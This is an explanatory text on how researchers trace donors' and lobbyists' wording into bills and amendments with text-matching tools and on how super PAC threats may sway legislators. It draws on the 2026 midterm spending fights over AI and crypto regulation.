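Legislators may also meet donors who already agree with them, or donors on both sides of an issue. In either case, access could be very unequal without changing the outcome. Donors who get a meeting may ask for a small change to a bill's text instead of a vote. Powell, in *Money and Internal Influence in Congress*, considers roll calls an unlikely place to find an effect of donations.

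## Tracing donors' wording in bills and amendments

A small change to a bill is easier to study than a private meeting because it leaves written evidence. If a company asks senators for an exemption and one of them later proposes it in almost the same words, a researcher can compare the two texts. It is harder to show that the company's donations influenced the senator's proposal.

### Why the details matter

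Two AI bills can have the same title and get the same votes even though one applies to 500 companies and the other to five. The difference may result from a definition, a spending threshold, an exemption or an effective date. Committees settle many of these details, often without a recorded vote.

In June 2026, the European Union postponed some of the AI Act's main rules on high-risk systems. According to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), the change followed both sustained industry pressure and worries that the EU wouldn't have its guidance ready in time. Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* reports that the European Parliament passed the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. That vote doesn't show which members wanted the delay, because the package contained other changes.

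A study of final votes can also miss who contributed to a law. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) compared the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health reform, with other bills from the same Congress and found that 312 of the act's 432 substantive sections shared policy ideas with 204 earlier bills. About a quarter of those bills had Republican sponsors, although every Republican in Congress opposed the law.

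*Buying Amendments?* (McKay 2019) argues that donations are most likely to work when a single legislator can deliver a private benefit without attracting bad publicity. An obscure amendment fits that description much better than a floor vote.

### How to match texts

The researcher first collects every version of the bill and every amendment, including those that failed. The researcher also collects texts from interest groups, such as letters, position papers and model bills, which are drafts that a group offers to legislators. Each text needs a date, because a letter can't be the source of an amendment written before it.

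The next step is to split the texts into sections or paragraphs, because one lobbyist's paragraph in a 900-page bill would hardly affect a comparison of whole documents.

A program then looks for matches. The usual method is local alignment, which comes from research on genetic sequences. It finds the stretches of two texts that match best by adding points for what they share and subtracting points for differences, so it can detect a copied passage even if someone has changed a few words. Because the method is slow, Wilkerson and colleagues first cut their 7.2 billion pairs of sections to about 1.6 million by discarding pairs with too little in common.

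Matching by meaning can find passages that someone has rewritten. A language model converts each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, used this method to compare lobby groups' papers with members' speeches and amendments. Texts on opposite sides of an issue can still score as very similar. A speech supporting the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data from the EU to the United States, scored 0.904 out of a maximum of 1 for similarity with a paper opposing it, almost as high as the 0.916 for two texts that agreed about pensions. Suresh and colleagues therefore used a second model to screen out pairs that probably contradicted each other.

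Many matches are just boilerplate, the standard legal language that appears in all sorts of bills. Wilkerson and colleagues trained a program to recognize boilerplate and remove it. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, instead reduced the score of any match that resembled lots of other matches:

adjusted score = raw score × (1 − average similarity to 1,000 random matches)

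If a match scores 200 and its average similarity to the others is 0.6, its adjusted score is 80. If the wording is more unusual and the average similarity is 0.1, the adjusted score is 180.

Finally, the researcher needs a cut-off above which a score counts as a match. The best way to set it is to run the program on unrelated texts and see how high they score. A higher cut-off produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones. In an investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, reporters compared nearly 1 million state bills with more than 2,100 model bills and counted only those that scored at least 80 out of 100. Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022) reports that they found 10,000 copied bills, of which 2,100 became law. The reporters estimated that another 10,000 bills were probably copies but scored below 80, so by that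 estimate the cut-off missed about half of the copied bills.

A cut-off score from one study may be useless in another. Wilkerson and colleagues used 1,046, but they scored matching characters, and programs that score whole words produce much lower numbers.

### An example with a definition of AI

Suppose a committee is working on an AI bill. These three texts are invented:

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
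| Original bill, March 1 | "Covered model" means an artificial intelligence model that cost more than $100 million to train and that the developer sells to the public. |
| Company's letter, April 3 | "Covered model" means an artificial intelligence model that cost more than $500 million to train and that the developer sells to the public, but does not include a model used mainly for research. |
| Senator's amendment, May 10 | "Covered model" means an artificial intelligence system that cost more than $500 million to train and that the developer sells to the public, but does not include any system used mainly for scientific research. |

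DSSG's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, a tool for finding copied text in state bills, adds 2 points for each matching word and subtracts 1 for each mismatch or gap. The letter and the amendment have 30 matching words, 3 mismatches and 1 gap:

score = (30 × 2) − 3 − 1 = 56

The original bill scores 43 against the company's letter, which was written a month later, because the company started from the bill's wording and edited it. So a score of 56 is weaker evidence of copying from the letter than it looks, even though an exact copy would score only 66.

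A better comparison therefore uses only the words that the letter and the amendment added. In the exemption at the end, 8 words match, 2 differ and 1 is extra, which gives a score of 16 − 2 − 1 = 13 out of a possible 20. To test whether 13 is unusual, the researcher can compare the company's exemption with 1,000 exemptions from bills on unrelated subjects, such as fishing and pensions. Many will contain "but does not include", which is worth 8 points by itself. If 10 of the 1,000 score 13 or more, chance would produce a match this good about 1 percent of the time.

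That is fairly strong evidence if the researcher had only one letter to check. If the committee received 200 letters that each asked for a different exemption, about 200 × 0.01 = 2 would match the amendment this well by chance. The fishing and pension bills also make the test a little too easy to pass, because they are unlikely to mention models or research. Research exemptions in older technology bills would be a tougher comparison.

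The new $500 million threshold adds only 2 points to the score, but it may be the best evidence in the example, especially if nobody else had proposed that number. Researchers therefore still need to read the texts. DSSG found that scores over 100 produced a decent set of matches, but a cut-off of 100 would miss even an exact copy of a definition this short.

Even a perfect match would only suggest where the wording came from. The senator may already have wanted a research exemption and asked the company to draft one, which would fit Hall and Deardorff's view of lobbying as a subsidy. Or the senator and the company may both have copied a university's letter.

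### Copying in the European Parliament

LobbyPlag, a German website, compared proposed amendments to the EU's data protection law with documents from lobbyists. It found 64 cases of identical text, according to The Daily Dot. Open Rights Group's *Data Protection Regulation* lists three British members whose amendments often contained lobbyists' wording: 25.45 percent of Malcolm Harbour's, 23.64 percent of Sajjad Karim's and 22.73 percent of Giles Chichester's. Despite the two decimal places, these percentages probably come from small numbers of amendments. For example, 14 out of 55 is 25.45 percent.

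EDRi, a digital rights group, reported that a parliamentary committee had adopted text from Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce, including a definition of pseudonymous data.

Harbour told The Independent that he had consulted extensively. LobbyPlag's founder, Marco Maas, said his team asked one German member where a change had come from, and the member had no idea because members have so many papers to read. Maas also accepts that parliamentarians need outside advice, according to DW.

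Critics of the privacy campaign replied that its supporters in Parliament had also copied from groups they agreed with. One supporter, Eva Lichtenberger, said that industry had sent hundreds of submissions and nonprofits far fewer. If so, a member who borrowed wording at random would mostly borrow from industry. To show that companies had a special advantage, LobbyPlag would have needed to compare the share of industry's requests that members copied with the same share for nonprofits.

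Campaigners have made similar claims about AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) blames industry lobbying for a narrower definition of AI systems in drafts of the AI Act. Kroet (2025) describes a report in which two campaign groups, drawing on interviews and lobby papers, argue that technology companies weakened the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An analysis on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website compares companies' messages with the European Commission's proposed changes to its digital rules.

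These comparisons are useful for finding leads, but a list of companies' successes doesn't show how often they failed. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained 134 pages of detailed proposed changes to the AI Act that Meta had sent to EU governments. A researcher could split those pages into separate requests, count how many were granted in the final law, and do the same for groups that wanted stricter rules.

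Ideology would still complicate the result, since a conservative member might use a company's wording because it suited their existing view of regulation. Bertuzzi (2026) reports a clear left-right divide in members' February 2026 amendments to the AI Act package.

### Model bills in the states

American state legislatures are a good place to study copying because one group can offer the same draft to many of them. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin compared nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a business lobbying group with state bills from 1995 to 2013. They estimated that 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones came from the proposals.

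That is about 0.8 percent of all introduced bills and 0.7 percent of all enacted bills. If the group had been especially good at getting its bills passed, its share of enacted bills should have been higher than its share of introduced bills, unless its bills were unusually controversial. So the study shows that legislators often used the group's drafts, but not that these bills were more likely than others to become law.

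Copying was more common in legislatures with part-time members, few staff and short sessions. Hertel-Fernandez argues in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* that legislators rely on businesses' drafts when they lack the time and resources to write their own, especially if they already sympathize with business. Businesses also tend to donate to sympathetic legislators, so donations and copying could be correlated even if the donations don't cause the copying.

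Two bills can also match because they share a source. DSSG's tool found nearly identical passages in a 2012 Louisiana abortion bill and a 2015 Wisconsin one. Wisconsin's legislators may have copied Louisiana's bill, or both states may have used a model bill that isn't public. *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws* (2016) describes LobbyBack, a program that groups similar bills and reconstructs the text they share. It could help a researcher recognize an unpublished model bill on AI, but it wouldn't reveal who wrote it.

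A bill without a match may still be based on someone else's draft. DSSG's tool does not count synonyms as matches, so a careful lobbyist can avoid detection by rewording each draft.

### Linking matches to donations

A researcher who collects only successful requests can't tell whether donors did better than other groups. Suppose donors wrote 30 of the 40 amendments that a committee copied from outside groups. If donors made 300 requests and other groups made 100, both had a success rate of 10 percent. The dataset therefore has to include requests that no legislator adopted and groups that gave no money.

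It should also have a row for each pairing of a group and a legislator. If a group sent the same request to 20 senators and had donated to 8 of them, the researcher can check whether those 8 were more likely to propose it:

offered(g, s) = group(g) + senator(s) + b × donation(g, s) + error(g, s)

Here offered(g, s) is 1 if senator s proposed what group g asked for and 0 otherwise, and the donation must have come before the amendment. The group term accounts for requests that were well written or easy to grant, and the senator term accounts for senators who propose many amendments. Neither accounts for a senator who already agreed with one particular group, so b can still include selection. The estimate can also look more precise than it is, because 200 groups and only 20 senators produce 4,000 pairs.

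McKay's research on the Affordable Care Act is the best example of this kind of study. University of Exeter's *New research shows "stunning influence" of health lobbyists over US politicians* describes data on the written preferences of 866 groups and 564 amendments that senators offered in committee. McKay used plagiarism software, among other methods, to find requests that senators had turned into amendments, and then compared groups that had donated with groups that had not:

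| Outcome | Donors | Non-donors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests met in the committee chair's draft | 41% | 22% |
| Share of requests met in the committee's report | 43% | 26% |
| Predicted chance of getting a requested amendment | 26% | 7% |

The odds that a senator proposed something a group wanted were at least 3.5 times as high if the group or its lobbyists had hosted a fundraiser for that senator. Multiplying the odds by 3.5 raises a 7 percent chance to about 21 percent. The result held after McKay accounted for the group's donations to the senator and the ideological agreement between them.

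But agreement on general ideology differs from agreement on a specific request. A hospital group probably knows which senators care about rural hospitals, and may hold its fundraisers for them. Donors may also have better lobbyists who make more realistic requests. McKay found that contributions had a larger effect when legislators showed no strong preference. This is some evidence against the explanation that donors give to senators who already agree with them, although a senator can have a preference without showing it.

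How much the amendments changed the law is also unclear. Most of the favorable wording in them never reached the bill, and donors' advantage was no larger in the committee's report than in the chair's draft. A senator could easily please a donor by proposing an amendment that was sure to fail. Even if the money led the senator to propose it, the donor would have gained little.

In a review of McKay's book for the Independent Institute, Michael Munger calls matching text an excellent measure of influence. That seems too strong, because a senator who already wanted a change might borrow a lobbyist's wording to save time. Munger also argues that lobbying has little net effect on policy because opposing groups counteract each other. This is compatible with McKay's results, since many small favors to individual groups could leave the main policy almost unchanged.

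How researchers measure similarity can also change the result. In *Legislation For Sale?*, Flaxman (2023) scored how friendly House members were to drug companies by comparing their health bills with model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that promotes pro-business laws. The drug industry's trade group had a seat on ALEC's private enterprise board. When industry donations to a member rose by one standard deviation, the member's score in the next Congress rose by between 0.009 and 0.118 standard deviations, depending on the similarity measure.

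The largest estimate is 13 times the smallest. Both of Flaxman's language methods used a bill's words but ignored their order, so a bill to limit drug prices might look similar to a model bill against limiting them. It is best to choose the measure in advance, as with the definition of an AI donor, and to check that the matching bills take the same side.

### Checking the machine against human coders

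Researchers can also use a language model to work out what an amendment would do. Suresh and colleagues gave ChatGPT the old and new versions of an article and asked it to write a sentence for a lobby group that wanted the change. ChatGPT correctly interpreted a change from "shall" to "should" as turning a requirement into a recommendation, whereas a word-matching program would treat the two versions as nearly identical.

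ChatGPT tended to invent explanations when an amendment deleted a whole article or added a new one. Suresh and colleagues therefore used only the 88,853 amendments, out of 104,996, that modified existing articles. This was sensible, but it excludes deletions of whole articles, which may be what a lobbyist wants most.

Suresh and colleagues had no list of true links between lobby groups and members to test the method against, so they used records of meetings, mostly from the following parliamentary term. Given one pair that had met and one that hadn't, the amendment method gave the pair that had met a higher score 77 percent of the time. A much simpler method, which multiplied the number of position papers from the lobby group by the number of amendments from the member, was right 72 percent of the time. Much of the apparent success may therefore come from busy lobby groups meeting busy members,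 although the amendment method had a bigger advantage among the highest-scoring pairs.

A low error rate can still produce mostly false matches when true ones are rare. In a test using speeches, the method flagged 32.5 percent of the pairs that had shared each other's posts on Twitter and 5 percent of the pairs that hadn't. Only about 0.8 percent of all possible pairs had shared posts, so out of 100,000 pairs, the method would correctly flag about 260 and flag about 4,960 others. Only about one flagged pair in 20 would have shared posts. Some of the others may agree without ever sharing a post, but a researcher shouldn't accuse a legislator on the basis of such a match. For this reason, Suresh and colleagues published results only for groups of members.

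The language models in that study date from 2023, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. A researcher still has to measure a model's error rate on the texts being analyzed, by comparing its answers with those of at least two human coders on a random sample. The coders should work blind, as when classifying speeches, and should also not see the model's answers.

The coders' own agreement comes first. Simple percentages can be misleading, because two people who nearly always answer "no match" will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

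kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the sample that Wilkerson and colleagues coded by hand, about 16 percent of the pairs shared a policy idea. Two coders who each said "match" at random 16 percent of the time would agree on 0.16² + 0.84², or about 73 percent, of the pairs. If they actually agreed on 90 percent, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be (0.90 − 0.73) ÷ (1 − 0.73) = 0.63, which is good but much less impressive than 90 percent sounds. When two members of Suresh's team sorted 200 documents into position papers and other texts, their kappa was only 0.4. Coders who disagree that often need clearer instructions before anyone uses their answers to test a machine.

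The program then needs separate scores for precision, the share of its matches that are correct, and recall, the share of true matches that it finds. Wilkerson and colleagues' program had a recall of 97.3 percent but a precision of 65 percent, so about a third of its matches were wrong. Most of the errors were boilerplate, and the researchers coded another 2,000 high-scoring pairs to improve the filter. The recall figure is slightly too high because the test sample came from the top half of the alignments and left out any paraphrase that the program had never aligned. Suresh's program for finding position papers had 95 percent precision but only 39 percent recall.

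The most dangerous errors in a study of donations are those that affect donors and non-donors differently. Suppose legislators adopt 20 percent of each group's requests. The machine finds 90 percent of the donors' successes, because their lawyers write in legislative language, but only 60 percent of the non-donors' successes, because they send informal letters. The recorded success rates are then 18 percent for donors and 12 percent for non-donors, a 6-point gap caused entirely by the machine's errors. Human reviewers therefore have to measure recall separately for each group, using a sample that includes requests the machine marked as failures.

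## Outside spending and threats against opponents

A legislator may give in to a donor's threat before the donor spends anything, which may help explain an old puzzle about money in politics.

### Why is there so little money?

In 1972, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why American campaign contributions, then about $200 million, were so small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars in public spending and regulatory costs at stake. If contributions buy policy, companies should be competing to contribute much more.

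Chamon and Kaplan illustrate the puzzle with sugar. By a government estimate, the federal sugar program was worth over $1 billion to the industry in 1998. The industry contributed $2.8 million in that two-year election cycle, or about $1 for every $700 of benefit.

Ansolabehere and colleagues suggested that contributions are a form of consumption: people donate because they enjoy taking part in politics. These donors don't need anything in return, so there is no reason to expect their contributions to grow with the value of the policy. This is plausible for individuals but less so for a sugar industry PAC. Chamon and Kaplan object that it doesn't explain why legislators support interest groups so much, or why contributions are often larger in lopsided races than in close ones.

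Part of the answer may be that companies spend money on influence in other ways, such as the lobbying and charity that Bombardini and Trebbi include in their totals. Chamon and Kaplan's answer is that groups get much of what they want by threatening to fund politicians' opponents.

### How a threat can work for free

In their model, an interest group wants a policy that voters dislike. It first announces what it will give each of two candidates, depending on what both of them do. In most earlier models, a candidate's payment depended only on her own position. The candidates then decide whether to support the policy, and each cares only about winning. A simple version is:

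A's lead = A's starting advantage + (money to A − money to B) − (votes the policy costs A − votes it costs B)

Suppose two candidates start even, and supporting the policy would lose either of them as many votes as $9,000 of campaigning would win. The group announces that if only one candidate supports the policy, it will give that candidate $10,000, and that it will give nothing if both support it or both refuse.

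| | B supports the policy | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A supports the policy | Even race, no money spent | A leads by $1,000 |
| A refuses | A trails by $1,000 | Even race, no money spent |

If B supports the policy, A is better off supporting it too. Refusing would save her votes worth $9,000, but the group would give B $10,000. If B refuses, A is still better off supporting it, because she loses votes worth $9,000 but receives $10,000. B faces the same choice, so both candidates support the policy, the race stays even, and the group keeps its money.

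This happens when the race is fairly close. In a lopsided race, the group focuses on the likely winner and combines a gift with a threat, as in the earlier example of the $2,000 donation.

A PAC can also use the same reserve to threaten many legislators at once. The 17 sugar PACs had $800,000 left over in 1998. If each of the 435 House winners feared that all of it would go to her opponent, the threats would add up to $348 million. Legally, though, a PAC could give a candidate only $10,000. Eleven of the PACs had at least that much in reserve, so together they could have threatened to give $110,000 to each winner's opponent. Those threats would add up to $48 million, or 40 times what the sugar PACs gave to House candidates.

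These totals count the same dollars hundreds of times, which is valid only if few members defy the industry. If 40 members had refused together, the $800,000 would have come to $20,000 each. A threat is therefore most powerful when each legislator expects the others to give in. Super PACs don't face the $10,000 limit and can spend their whole reserve on one race. Chamon and Kaplan predict that removing limits increases interest groups' influence but could reduce their spending, because bigger threats achieve more by themselves.

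The model's weakest assumption is that the group always carries out its threats. Once a legislator has refused, paying for a campaign against her won't recover her vote. A group that plans to be around for many elections has more reason to fund such a campaign, because punishing one legislator warns the rest. The model also leaves out primaries, where Chamon and Kaplan say this kind of punishment often happens.

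"The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions" tests some predictions of its model of threats to fund opponents, using House elections from 1984 to 1990. PACs that gave to both parties almost never funded both candidates in the same race, and they gave more to lopsided winners than to candidates in close races. Both patterns fit the model, but they also fit PACs that want access to the likely winner and would rather not annoy that candidate by funding the opponent.

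The direct evidence of threats is anecdotal. In the 1990s, many Democrats supported laws and lawsuits against the tobacco industry. Between 1990 and 1998, the Republican share of donations from tobacco PACs rose from 51 to 79 percent, and the total almost quadrupled. The industry may have been punishing Democrats or just helping the friendlier party.

### What a study of donations would find

Suppose a group threatens 100 legislators, of whom 40 already support its bill. The threat wins over another 25. The group then runs attack ads against 5 of the 35 who still refuse.

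| | Voted for the bill | Voted against |
|---|---|---|
| Group spent nothing | 65 | 30 |
| Group ran attack ads | 0 | 5 |

None of the 100 legislators received a donation, so a study of donations has nothing to compare. Adding the ads to the data would be misleading. Support is 68 percent among legislators the group left alone and zero among those it attacked, so the spending appears to have failed or backfired, even though the threat changed 25 votes.

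Fixed effects don't help, because the 25 legislators who changed their minds received nothing before or after the threat. An event study of donations doesn't help either, because these legislators have no donation dates. The researcher needs to measure how much each legislator had to fear from the group, whether or not it spent anything on her race.

### Fairshake and Sherrod Brown

Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, is one group that could make such threats. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) describes Fairshake's model as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who oppose the regulations it prefers, and spending on allies in both parties.

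Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, lost his seat in 2024. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) quotes Fairshake's announcement that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat in 2026 and won, although the industry spent $64 million to stop him.

Without the money, Brown might still have lost in 2024 and might have won by more in 2026, so neither result shows what effect it had. But a threat's effect depends on what legislators believe, so Fairshake's claim about 2024 could have influenced Congress even if it was false. White thinks much of the crypto PACs' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the 2026 results have weakened it.

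Fairshake's own account of 2026 is much more positive. A spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White's count, which differs slightly, separates the races by how competitive they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. It spent about half of its $154.5 million backing candidates who lost.

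### Why a win rate measures the choice of races

Two hypothetical super PACs each spend money in 100 races. The cautious one backs 80 candidates who are certain to win and 20 in toss-ups, and its money has no effect. On average, 80 + 10 = 90 of its candidates win. The bold one backs 20 certain winners and 80 candidates in toss-ups, and its money raises each of those 80 candidates' chances from 50 to 60 percent. On average, 20 + 48 = 68 of its candidates win. The cautious PAC has the higher win rate even though its money changed no results, while the bold PAC's money won about 8 additional races.

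A fairer measure is:

extra wins = actual wins − wins expected without the money

If each of Fairshake's 18 competitive races had been a coin toss, its candidates could have expected 9 wins without its help. They won 10. Chance would typically move that number by about 2, so the result is consistent with no effect, but also with spending that raised each candidate's chances by 10 percentage points. Some of these candidates may also have started as underdogs. Citation Needed, White's website, lists ratings and results for individual races, which could provide better estimates than a coin toss. The ratings should come from before Fairshake started spending, since later ones may reflect its ads.

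Crypto money did better in competitive primaries, where $30.8 million of the industry's $48.5 million backed winners. But some of the industry's attempts to defeat candidates there failed. Fortune (2026) reports that Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the Democratic primary for an Illinois Senate seat, and she won. La Shawn Ford, who had supported state regulation of AI and crypto, won a House primary in the same state. According to White, crypto groups had spent $2.5 million against him.

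### Who paid for the AI campaigns

AI donors used similar methods in 2026, but they were on opposing sides. This table is based mainly on Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, a guide updated three days after the election:

| Network | What it wants | Main funders | Affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides state AI laws | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman | Think Big (for Democrats), American Mission (for Republicans) |
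| Public First | Binding rules for the leading AI developers, with support from both parties | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers | Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats), Defending Our Values (for Republicans) |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | To make AI industry money a political liability | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | None listed |

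Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit, and Amodei gave $1 million to the network. Sledge reports that Anthropic prohibited the nonprofit from spending the $40 million on elections, although a gift for other purposes can free up money for campaigns.

Gage reports that AI super PACs spent $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that favor stronger rules or oppose the industry's influence. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Both totals predate the post-election reports due on December 3, so they may be too low.

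Estimates for individual races also vary. In South Carolina's Senate race, federal records showed $3.2 million from Leading the Future's network by November 6, while press reports put the figure at $4.8 million.

### The attack on Alex Bores

The biggest fight was the June primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a higher figure, possibly because it includes allied groups such as Chris Larsen's super PAC.

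Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and, according to Rogelberg, rejected both sides. Leading the Future could say that it had punished its target, but its campaign did little to change who makes AI policy, since Lasher also supported the safety law.

It was also an ambiguous warning to other legislators. A legislator considering a strict AI bill could see that Leading the Future might spend $8 million against her, but also that Public First might spend almost twice as much to defend her. Chamon and Kaplan's model has only one interest group, so it doesn't cover this situation. A promise of protection could cancel the threat, or legislators might worry more about the attack because they can't be sure the help will arrive.

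The industry attacked Bores but not Lasher, so other legislators may conclude that voting for AI regulation is safe but leading the effort is dangerous. This effect would not show up in final votes, but it might show up in who sponsors strict bills.

### What happened in November

In April, Leading the Future told Fox News that wins in the North Carolina, Texas and Illinois primaries had allowed it to expand. In November, it lost the three competitive general-election races Gage lists, where it backed Darline Graham in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Its wins came in safe seats and in a Florida district where Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, beat a Republican backed by Public First's network.

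Public First's Democratic candidates won, including Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, but most of its Republican candidates lost. The exception was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night. The network had the same goal for both groups of candidates, so the difference strongly suggests that the results depended more on party than on AI money.

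All ten candidates targeted by Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together lost. A count of 11 includes Jon Husted, Brown's opponent, twice because both groups list him. Most of the ten were Republicans, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the Democratic wave.

None of these groups says it is giving up. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million and said it was committed to a "multi-cycle effort." Public First's Brad Carson said, "We showed our might." Guardrails Alliance said it wanted to make AI money "politically toxic." But Stan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

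### Comparing legislators who have more and less to fear

To look for the effect of a threat, a researcher can compare legislators who are more and less exposed to it, before and after it becomes known. Exposure is how much damage the group could plausibly do to a particular legislator. It has to come from facts that were settled before the threat, such as:

- whether she faces an election soon
- whether challengers can still enter her primary
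- how narrowly she won her last primary
- how much money she has for her own defense
- how much advertising costs in her district

The researcher also needs a date. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, and Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, described the aim of such groups as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them. An announcement like this can frighten legislators long before any ads run. The equation is:

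position(i, t) = legislator(i) + month(t) + b × exposed(i) × after(t) + error(i, t)

Here exposed(i) is 1 for legislators with more to fear, and after(t) is 1 once the group has announced its fund. The coefficient b is the extra movement among exposed legislators. In this invented example, the position is public support for preemption:

| | Before the fund | After the fund |
|---|---|---|
| More exposed | 30% | 40% |
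| Less exposed | 30% | 34% |

The estimated effect is (40 − 30) − (34 − 30) = 6 percentage points. Like any difference-in-differences estimate, it depends on parallel trends.

An attack on a colleague can serve as a second event. State legislators who had sponsored bills similar to Bores's had more reason to worry about the ads against him than those who had sponsored data privacy bills. If the AI sponsors became less likely to introduce more AI bills after the ads began, while the privacy sponsors kept introducing privacy bills at the same rate, the ads may have scared the AI sponsors. Public First's support for Bores would complicate the comparison, because it gave the AI sponsors a reason to feel safer.

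### The comparison group may be frightened too

A super PAC with tens of millions of dollars can worry even legislators who seem safe. If nobody in the example would have changed position without the fund, it moved the more exposed legislators by 10 points and the others by 4. The study reports only the difference:

measured effect = effect on more exposed legislators − effect on less exposed legislators

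If the super PAC frightened all legislators equally, the measured effect would be zero. The estimate is usually too low, but it could be too high if legislators in very safe seats denounced the super PAC and moved away from its position, widening the gap between them and other legislators.

The best solution is to find legislators who face almost no electoral threat. Retiring members don't have to worry about a challenger, but retirement changes their behavior in other ways. A House member who has no primary opponent when the state's filing period closes is probably safe from a primary challenge until the next cycle. Filing deadlines differ between states, so in any given month only some members are still exposed. But a group that promises to be active again in 2028 can still worry members who are safe for now.

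Researchers can also compare senators who face election soon with those who don't. About a third of senators face voters every two years, on a schedule set long before AI was an issue. Senators with elections in 2026 had more to fear that year than those whose terms ran until 2029 or 2031. But there are so few senators that a simple comparison can detect only large effects. If half of them hold the position being studied, comparing 33 exposed senators with the other 67 gives a minimum detectable effect of about 30 percentage points. Tracking each senator over time could be more precise, but the effect of a typical threat would still be hard to detect. Close primaries are also too rare to solve the problem.

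### Voters changed their minds at the same time

While AI groups were raising money, many voters were turning against data centers. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that this anger helped shape key races. In an exit poll cited by Gage, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Candidates responded with ads about holding technology companies accountable. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with such ads, whereas the group had found only two ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. The group campaigns for tougher rules on technology companies, so it has a reason to emphasize this change, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

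The month term removes the effect of a change in public opinion only if that change affects exposed and less exposed legislators equally. It probably doesn't, because a legislator who could easily lose has more reason to follow both donors and voters. Suppose Leading the Future's threat moves exposed legislators 8 points toward lighter regulation, while angry voters move them 8 points the other way. The study would find no effect of the threat. When a group wants stricter rules, its money and voters push legislators in the same direction, so the study would overstate the money's effect.

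Researchers can reduce this problem by studying provisions that matter to the industry but that few voters have heard of, such as which agency enforces a reporting rule. If exposed legislators move toward the industry on those provisions while moving toward voters on data centers, a threat becomes a more plausible explanation. Regular polls in each state or district would also help, because researchers could compare legislators whose voters had changed their minds by similar amounts.

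Public opinion can also weaken the threat. One ad in the Tech Oversight Project's collection attacked Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support. In the earlier example, suppose the candidate loses $4,000 worth of votes in a backlash against taking the group's $10,000. The money is then worth only $6,000 to her, less than the $9,000 in votes she loses by supporting the policy. Her opponent can refuse and come out $3,000 ahead, so the threat no longer works.

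The 2026 election results are a poor event for testing the effect of threats. If legislators start supporting stricter AI rules in 2027, they may have stopped fearing the industry's money, or they may have learned from the election that voters want those rules. The announcement of a new fund is a better event, because legislators learn from it how much a group can spend but very little about what voters think.

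## What AI policy leaves on the public record

To study either donations or threats, researchers need a record of what legislators did. Congress has debated AI a great deal since 2025 but has held few recorded votes on it, and most of those were nearly unanimous or split by party. Researchers will also need other records, such as amendments and public statements, as well as votes in state legislatures.

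### Recorded votes in Congress

These are the main votes through mid-September 2026:

| Date | Vote | Tally | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House committee rejects an amendment to remove a moratorium on state AI laws | 24–29 | Isolates AI, but probably split by party |
| May 2025 | House passes a budget package that contains the moratorium | 215–214, with 1 "present" | Very little about AI |
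| July 1, 2025 | Senate removes the moratorium | 99–1 | Isolates AI, but has almost no variation |
| July 1 and 3, 2025 | Senate and House pass the package without the moratorium | 51–50 and 218–214 | Nothing about AI |
| March 2026 | House committee approves the KIDS Act, which includes chatbot rules | 28–24 | Little, because no Democrat voted for it |
| June 25, 2026 | House committee approves ten AI bills | 29–0 to 34–1 | Almost no variation |
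| June 29, 2026 | House passes a revised KIDS Act | 267–117 | Divides both parties, but AI is a small part of the bill |
| September 16, 2026 | House passes a bill on data center costs | 417–3 | Almost no variation |

The Clerk of the House's *U.S. House of Representatives Roll Call Votes* (2026) is the place to check for later House votes.

The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. According to the Senate Press Gallery (2025), the Senate voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted no. If half the senators had received AI money, support for removing the moratorium could have differed by at most 2 percentage points between recipients and the other senators.

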